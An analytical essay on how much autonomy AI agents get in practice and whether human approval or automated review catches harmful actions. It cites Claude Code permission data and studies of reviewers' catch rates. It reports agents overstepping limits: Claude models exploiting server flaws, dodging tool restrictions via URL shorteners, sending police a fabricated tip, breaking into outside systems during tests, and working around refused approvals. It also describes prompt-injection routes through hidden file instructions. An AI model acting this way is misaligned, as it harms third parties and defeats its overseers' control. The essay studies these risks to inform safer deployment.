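About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible actions. That is a small share, but a long job contains many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 calls would have roughly a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some agents would almost never take one while others would do so every day.

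Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The data therefore include little on how hospitals or banks use agents. They also exclude agents that run on other companies' models. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, which Anthropic could not separate from real work.

### Sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, the default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

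A session with automatic approval is not necessarily at L5, because the user can still interrupt Claude Code, explain what is wrong and let it continue. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is much closer to the consultant's role at L3. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so many users would have been nearby when the agent stopped.

Experienced users may interrupt more because they are actively supervising, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. Users did not interrupt about 91% of turns, and the data cannot show whether they were watching and saw no need to step in, or were away.

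### Permissions that people had already given away

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which lets Claude Code run almost everything without asking. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent's mistakes should not reach the user's own files. The 25% figure does not separate sessions in such environments from sessions on an ordinary laptop with access to live systems.

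Other users kept the approval requests but gave the agent broad standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, for instance to copy or delete files. Five per cent of users had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed all use of a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

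62% of users had at least once either used the bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. This figure does not measure how many work that way regularly.

Users approved nearly all the requests they still received. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and the August figure was 97%. Most requests probably concern harmless commands, which would partly explain the high rate even if users were careful. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions, so they evidently engaged more with the direction of the work than with its separate steps.

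Anthropic chose these figures to support its case for changing the default, and no outside body appears to have audited them. Even so, they strongly suggest that in practice coding agents do not wait for a considered human decision before each risky step.

### Automated review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Auto mode is a form of automated action review, in which a separate model or rule system, instead of a person, allows or blocks each proposed action. In auto mode, this is a classifier model that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it returns to manual approval.

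Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Auto mode also ignores the broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, so some users now have more checks than before. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Business customers on Enterprise plans and cloud platforms initially had to opt in to auto mode. Version 2.1.283 made it the default for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) dates that version to late September. Organisations can still set a different default.

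On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* explains that the company had merged those apps with Cowork, its agent for carrying out whole tasks. The October change therefore affects people who have never written code and may be less able to judge what an agent is doing on their computer. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November list no further change to the default, but they record that a beta feature for operating a user's desktop applications began to reach Team and Enterprise plans on 20 November.

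Auto mode is hard to place on the L scale. It isn't quite L4, because a model rather than the user approves most consequential actions. The session resembles L3 if the user is watching and correcting the agent's course, but if the user has left, it resembles L5 until the agent meets an obstacle that only a person can remove.

Anthropic has been removing some of these obstacles. Claude Code asks for a person's approval before certain dangerous deletions, even in auto mode. Since 23 September, if nobody answers within two minutes, it has refused the deletion and carried on with other work, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). This handles the deletion cautiously, but it also lets an unattended session run for longer.

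### Are most production agents at the intermediate levels?

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that people took part in most of what agents did up to early 2026. Up to 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample had some human involvement, and most systems in Pan and colleagues' survey returned to a person within ten steps. Neither result shows that agents operate specifically at L2 to L4, because both include work at L1, where the person makes every decision.

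There is no agreed definition of an agent, so estimates of how autonomous deployed agents are depend on which systems are counted. Lassiter and Bent note that systems that merely call a tool may also be described as agents, and including them raises the number of L1 agents in a survey. The Index excluded products below L2, so it cannot show what share of all agents are at L1.

Counting agents and counting actions can give opposite answers. The retailer might have nine L4 agents that each take 10 actions a day and one L5 agent that checks competitors' prices 910 times a day. Ninety per cent of its agents would then be at an intermediate level, but they would perform only 9% of its 1,000 daily actions. Anthropic's sample has this kind of imbalance, since a coding agent that edits files 500 times appears in it far more often than an agent that settles a refund in four calls. Counting products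 has a different drawback, because it gives a product with a million users the same weight as one with a few thousand.

Sessions are a more natural unit, but a session's autonomy level depends on where the work is considered to end. A team at Adobe runs Claude Code in auto mode to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review the finished code changes. If nobody intervenes while the agent is working, the session looks like L5, but it looks like L4 if the work includes everything up to publication, because an engineer still has to review the result.

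The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of unit. The Index would give its top rating, L5, to a Breeze agent that updates customer records without approval and has access only to a few internal tools. The same agent could be at Level 3, the middle of the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, if it refers anything outside its limits to a person. ExxonMobil's scale would probably put it at A4. On the T scale, it could be at the top level, T4, or have status U if nobody has specified its limits.

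## The argument for intermediate levels

The argument for L2 to L4 is mainly about costs:

1. Agents still make mistakes, and they sometimes exceed their instructions.
2. Some of these errors are expensive.
3. A checkpoint, where the agent waits for a person, can stop some errors before they do harm.
4. Checking every action would cost more than it saved.
5. People should therefore check the actions with the highest expected loss and let the agent get on with the rest.

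There is good evidence that agents make errors, some of them expensive. How many errors a checkpoint stops, and how much it costs, vary by deployment. None of the items in the list requires a human checker, which matters more as automated checks improve.

### Errors on real websites

Recent evidence from Anthropic's tests and internal use of its own models shows that agents still make mistakes. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that they should have left alone, reached data that a site had restricted with an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

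In one case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

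The tip ended up as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic found most of the cases by going back through transcripts in a review that began in July. An L5 agent's log would help just as little if nobody read it until weeks after the agent acted.

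A person approving each submission would probably have stopped the tip, since the message was plainly invented. But having someone approve thousands of small test tasks on random pages would make little sense. A software rule that blocked form submissions would have taken far less effort. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

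Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Its report is therefore evidence that these errors happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

Published error rates vary widely with what researchers count. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, but the tasks came from known failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of under 0.01% of completions for getting around restrictions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long job can contain hundreds. The figure also leaves out anything Anthropic's monitoring missed. Even at 0.01%, a company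 whose agents produced a million completions a day would have 100 such cases each day.

Some errors do much more damage than a false tip. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

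These tests called for hacking, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the rate of 9 in 43 does not apply to office work. The database deletion at PocketOS is better evidence about ordinary deployments, because that agent was doing a routine task.

### Errors over many steps

Even a low error rate can spoil a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is about 60% over 50 steps (0.99^50) and about 37% over 100. To have a 99% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, it would need to get about 99.98% of steps right.

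The 60% figure applies only when errors are independent, and real errors rarely are. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy, it will probably get many steps of that job wrong, while other jobs go perfectly. With a 1% error rate at every step, the chance of 50 clean steps could be as high as 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few jobs, or as low as 50%, if no job ever contains more than one error.

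Agents can also correct their own errors. A coding agent can run its tests and fix the code when they fail. If it repairs nine in ten errors before they matter, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected error rises to about 95%.

Much of an agent's reliability depends on the software around the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from adding things such as persistent memory, reusable procedures and limits on what the agent can execute, without changing the model. This is another reason to measure the reliability of the whole deployment.

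But an agent can repair only errors it can see and undo. It can rewrite a file that fails a test, but it can't recall an email sent to the wrong customer. Trying again can also cause trouble. Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This tendency is useful when a card fails and the agent finds another way to pay, but harmful when the obstacle is a rule.

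A checkpoint breaks a long job into shorter ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error. If the reviewer spots a mistake at a checkpoint after those ten steps, the agent has at most ten steps to redo. Most of the business agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for ten steps or fewer.

### When a check pays for itself

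Four quantities determine whether a check is worth making:

- *p* is the probability that the action is wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches in time.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action that nobody can recover afterwards.
- *k* is the cost of the check, including the delay.

The check pays when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $500, checking an action costs $1, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Without checks, the average loss is $5 per action. Checking every action prevents $4 of that loss (0.01 × 0.8 × $500), for a net saving of $3 per action.

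The retailer can use the same error and catch rates to decide which refunds to check. If a wrongly paid refund can't be recovered, *L* is the size of the refund, and a $1 check is worth making on any refund above $125. Checking the $40 kettle refund would save 32 cents on average, which is less than the check costs, so the agent should issue it without a check. Checking the $900 laptop refund would save $7.20 on average, so that check is worth making. On these assumptions, the retailer's $200 limit is a little too high, but it would be right if each check cost $1.60.

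Reviewers also reject some correct actions, and the calculation should include the cost of these mistakes. If the support worker wrongly blocks 2% of good refunds, and each mistake costs $20 in complaints and extra work, checking costs about 40 cents more per action. In the $500 example, this reduces the net benefit from $3 to about $2.60.

The sum also has to cover losses to other people, because an organisation that counts only its own losses will check too little. The false murder tip did Anthropic very little harm, but it could have wasted investigators' time and distressed the victim's family.

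This reasoning mainly supports L4, where a person approves consequential actions. At L2 and L3, people also help the agent make fewer errors. Suppose the support worker tells the refund agent that one courier depot often marks parcels as delivered before they leave the building. That answer takes a minute and could prevent the same mistake in 20 claims. This fits the finding that Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual actions.

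Another reason for L2, according to Feng and colleagues, is that people develop skills by doing part of the work themselves. Without that practice, the catch rate could eventually fall, because a support worker who has not decided a claim in two years may no longer be good at spotting a bad decision.

### The same average with a worse tail

Now suppose that 0.01% of actions are wrong, but each wrong action costs $50,000. The average loss is still $5 per action, and a check that catches 80% of errors still saves $4 per action. The rule gives the same result in both cases, although the risks are very different. The table compares the two cases over 1,000 unchecked actions, assuming errors are independent.

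| | 1% chance of losing $500 | 0.01% chance of losing $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of no loss at all | Practically zero | About 90% |
| Chance of losing $50,000 or more | Practically zero | About 10% |

A small retailer can budget for about ten losses of $500 but might not survive one of $50,000. It can't tell from the average whether it faces that risk, so it needs a limit on its largest possible loss as well as a rule based on the average.

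Rare errors are also hard to measure. In the $50,000 case, a trial of 1,000 actions would usually finish without a mistake, but that result would rule out only error rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At 0.3%, the average loss would be $150 per action, 30 times the retailer's estimate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, the retailer would need about 30,000 actions without a mistake.

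Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, consider such rare failures a central problem for software built around agents. An agent chooses from a much wider range of actions than a conventional program, whose code largely limits what it normally does. The agent's unlikely actions can include unsafe tool use or data leaks that its designers did not foresee. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that software outside the agent should enforce its limits, with human checkpoints inside those limits.

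A cap of this kind can limit rare, large losses less expensively than a reviewer can. If the payment system rejects any refund above $1,000, no single refund can cost $50,000, however badly the agent behaves. The cap also works without anyone's attention, whereas a reviewer who sees one bad action in 10,000 is unlikely to keep catching 80% of such actions. The agent could still make many smaller errors in quick succession, so the retailer would also need a daily limit.

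### What checking costs

The $1 price holds only if a reviewer is available when the agent stops. Some agents now work for longer than any reviewer's shift, and Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If an agent asks for approval at eight in the evening and nobody answers until nine the next morning, the work stops for 13 hours. If each hour of delay costs $20, the check costs at least $260. With a 1% error rate and an 80% catch rate, the check is worth paying for only if a mistake would cost more than $32,500.

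In some work, such as a bank's fraud screening, there is no time to check decisions before they take effect, but the bank can examine a sample of them afterwards.

It also matters who would do the work otherwise. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong may still be more accurate than the support worker, in which case sending more claims back to the worker would add errors.

The most serious difficulty for the argument is that a person may not be the best checker. Suppose the organisation in the $500 illustration adds an automated action review that costs one cent per action and catches 80% of the errors, leaving an error rate of 0.2%. A human check that catches 80% of the remaining errors would then save 80 cents per action (0.002 × 0.8 × $500) but cost $1. On these figures the organisation should drop the human check, even though it would catch most of the remaining errors.

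The figures are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. The automated review might be worst at spotting the largest errors, or it might miss the same ones that people miss. An organisation that could not survive a single $50,000 loss might also keep a person involved even when human approval isn't worth it on average. But the example shows that human approval may not be justified even if agents keep making mistakes. The case for intermediate levels also depends on people catching enough of the mistakes that cheaper controls miss.

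### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Much of the case for greater autonomy rests on how quickly agents are improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

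In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. Two more doublings would take the horizon past 100 hours by the middle of 2027. Requiring approval every few minutes would waste much of what such a model could do.

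But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon for each model, which can be far shorter. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would take only about 14 months to reach 14.5 hours. Even then, an 80% success rate would be too low for most retailers, because the agent would get one refund in five wrong.

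A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The agent might hand in an incomplete file or delete a database. A 50% success rate could be good enough for unsupervised work if the agent writes code in an isolated environment and reliable tests can check it. A failed attempt wastes some computing time, and the agent can start again. If attempts were independent, three would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But the retailer cannot attempt the laptop refund three times and keep the best result.

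Many decisions have no answer that a test can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a customer is telling the truth about a missing laptop is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program that has tests.

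The length of the horizons is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but the horizons were less stable. If the estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

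Results inside companies may also lag behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, an organisation would be unwise to set an agent's autonomy from METR's figures without testing the agent on the organisation's own work.

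METR's results do support reviewing autonomy levels often. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an approval rule that made sense in January could slow work for little benefit by the end of the year.

### The case against any full autonomy

Other critics think that the argument from expected loss concedes too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank systems by how much the model determines what happens next, from programs whose operation the model's output doesn't affect to fully autonomous agents that write and run new code of their own. They see benefits and risks at every level, but consider the safety risks of full autonomy too great because those risks can affect human life. They think semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control,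 offer a better balance.

Their historical example is from 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the separate warning systems. A system with the authority to respond by itself might have started a nuclear war.

The expected-loss rule also supports a human check on missile warnings. A mistake could kill millions of people, so the check is worth almost any delay, even if errors are extremely rare. It does not follow that a person should check a $40 refund. Increasing risk is a reason to demand more benefit at each level of autonomy, but it does not alone show that the risk always outweighs the benefit at the highest level. If it did, the same reasoning could rule out L4 in favour of L3.

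Mitchell and colleagues also define their top level of autonomy differently from the L scale. A refund agent at L5 with four fixed tools and a $100 limit would fall short of their top level because it never writes code. A coding agent writes and runs new code even at L3, where its user watches and corrects it. A ban based on their definition could therefore allow the unsupervised refund agent while restricting the supervised coding agent, depending on how strictly regulators interpret the definition.

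A ban on development would also be hard to apply. If Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy is a design choice, a company can turn an L4 agent into an L5 agent by removing its approval gate. Regulators would have to restrict either the models that make this possible or the products that allow it.

Still, Mitchell and colleagues' position has an advantage over the expected-loss rule because it does not depend on estimates. To grant L5 under that rule, an organisation has to know how often the agent errs and how much it could lose from an error. It may know neither if the agent has broad access to its systems, and that access may grow after approval. In that case, a prohibition is easier to defend than a calculation with invented numbers. This objection to the rule is much weaker when software limits the possible loss, as it does for a refund agent that cannot pay out more than $100 per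 claim or exceed a daily total.

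## Whether human approval catches harmful actions

The case for L2 to L4 depends on how many wrong actions the person involved catches in time. The worked examples above use an assumed catch rate of 80%, at which many checks are worthwhile. In two experiments from August 2026, people refused about 14% and about 60% of the actions they should have refused.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Approval is meaningful only if the reviewer could have refused for a good reason. They need to see what the agent is about to do and what it will affect, understand whether that fits the original request, and have the time and authority to say no. Suppose a support worker's screen shows only "Refund order 5519, $900?" and the courier's record that the order was delivered is on another system. The worker can't see the reason to refuse, so their approval doesn't check the agent's decision.

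Coding agents often ask for approval in a similar way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent run everything without asking, in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file.

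Even a complete description of an agent's next action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

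Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people catch harmful requests when the approval screen shows them more. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
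| The exact action, with its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. The further gain from arranging it well is uncertain, because only 20 people used each screen. With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although they had every relevant fact and nothing else to do. They also took 33 seconds per request, twice as long as people with the short description. At that rate, one worker would need about two and three-quarter hours to review the retailer's 300 daily claims.

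Requiring human approval also has little value if the agent can reach the same result by a route that doesn't need approval. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran its experiment while deciding whether to make automated review the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because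 only the text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated action review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also published the overlap between auto mode's decisions and the testers', which shows how much a person would add. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Together they stopped 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

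The extra protection is this small partly because the testers did worst on the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 6 of those 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

A 13.6% catch rate also changes the result of the expected-loss rule. In the earlier example, where 1% of actions are wrong and each error costs $500, a $1 check would prevent only 68 cents of loss on average, so it would no longer be worth making.

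### How far to trust the 14%

The study's setting was artificial, which could bias the results in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. But the testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a throwaway environment could do much harm. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own work has a better reason to stop.

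Anthropic, which designed the comparison, also had an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code and wanted to change the default. It does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or auto mode blocked during the experiment, and a reviewer can reach any catch rate by blocking enough. Auto mode probably did not reach its catch rate this way. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that in an earlier evaluation the system had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents.

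In the same evaluation, auto mode appeared to do less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

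A person should have an advantage in these cases, because users know what they meant. The planted commands gave testers little chance to use that knowledge, since the danger was supposed to be plain from the command itself. Anthropic does not offer auto mode as a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high, and the experiment measured ordinary human review, which was evidently not careful.

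Data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is a rate for Claude Code as a whole.

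The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that might still work. A software package's instructions could tell the agent to run a command that fetches some model files before running the tests. The command would look like normal setup, but the tool it uses would secretly send the user's data to the attacker.

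A person would probably approve that command too, so this case doesn't support going back to manual approval. Willison's conclusion was to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Seven unwanted actions in a simulated day

The other experiment tested people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed results from 113 US residents who supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

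Participants worked under one of three permission designs. Some approved or refused every action. For others, a model allowed the actions it classified as fitting the request and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

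| Permission design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant wanted to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

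In the second design, the model passed all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Human approval made the assistant more useful but less safe than if the system had blocked every action the model did not allow. Blocking would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

Some of these approvals were surely reasonable. A user is entitled to accept help they did not ask for, and 88% of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the share of overreach this group blocked from 60% to about 68%. Other approvals are harder to explain as considered choices. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should do in similar cases. During the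 day, those who wrote rules saw 56 overreach prompts that matched cases where they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them.

The actions were simulated, so nobody lost money or exposed real messages, and participants took only about 11 minutes on average. Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Without those extra people, the rules still blocked less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The gap was 25 percentage points instead of 20, but only 16 people with rules remained in that analysis. The difference between the rules and the model's review was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

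### Why the rates differ so much

Bad actions were far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants who approved everything saw one about every two or three prompts and had good reason to expect another. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues made half their requests harmful, and their volunteers also refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did.

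Long sessions explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Even early in a session, when they had seen too few prompts for fatigue to have much effect, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, already far below 60%. The later drop to 5% is also serious.

The participants also had different jobs. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task, and each prompt interrupted it. The wording probably mattered too, because anyone can understand the consequence of "Read your private messages", while a developer has to stop and work out what a command would do. Professional testers could presumably do this for a clearly dangerous command, but only if they read it.

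The studies also defined bad actions differently. Yan's definition of overreach includes $12 travel insurance, which some people want, so 60% may understate the share of unwanted actions that participants would stop. The most useful next experiment would vary only how often bad actions occur, which no study has done.

Neither 14% nor 60% is therefore the rate at which people generally catch harmful actions, and an organisation should ask which study its own approvals resemble. A developer who spends all afternoon approving commands, hardly any of which are harmful, is much like Anthropic's testers. A finance manager who receives three payment requests a day, each with a plain statement of who gets the money and why, is closer to Yan's participants. But the manager will see bad requests much less often than those participants did.

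### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise it and handle whatever it cannot. But the person gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Later experiments documented automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it is usually right.

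People who approve an agent's actions see little benefit from reading each request carefully. If one request in a thousand is harmful, reading the other 999 takes time but produces the same visible result as approving them unread. Pressure to finish the work also encourages reviewers to approve requests without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

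People are also poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible checks. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with faulty code (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones they got right. Time spent was therefore a much better sign of a proper check than the programmer's confidence.

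A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when they had just seen the agent's code fail its checks, and 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an organisation can't count on one alarming incident to keep its reviewers careful.

Attackers can exploit this inattention. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong.

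Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires. If they are right, a catch rate measured in an agent's first month will overstate the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch in its second year. Their evidence is mostly about automation and generative AI in general, so it is still unclear how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents.

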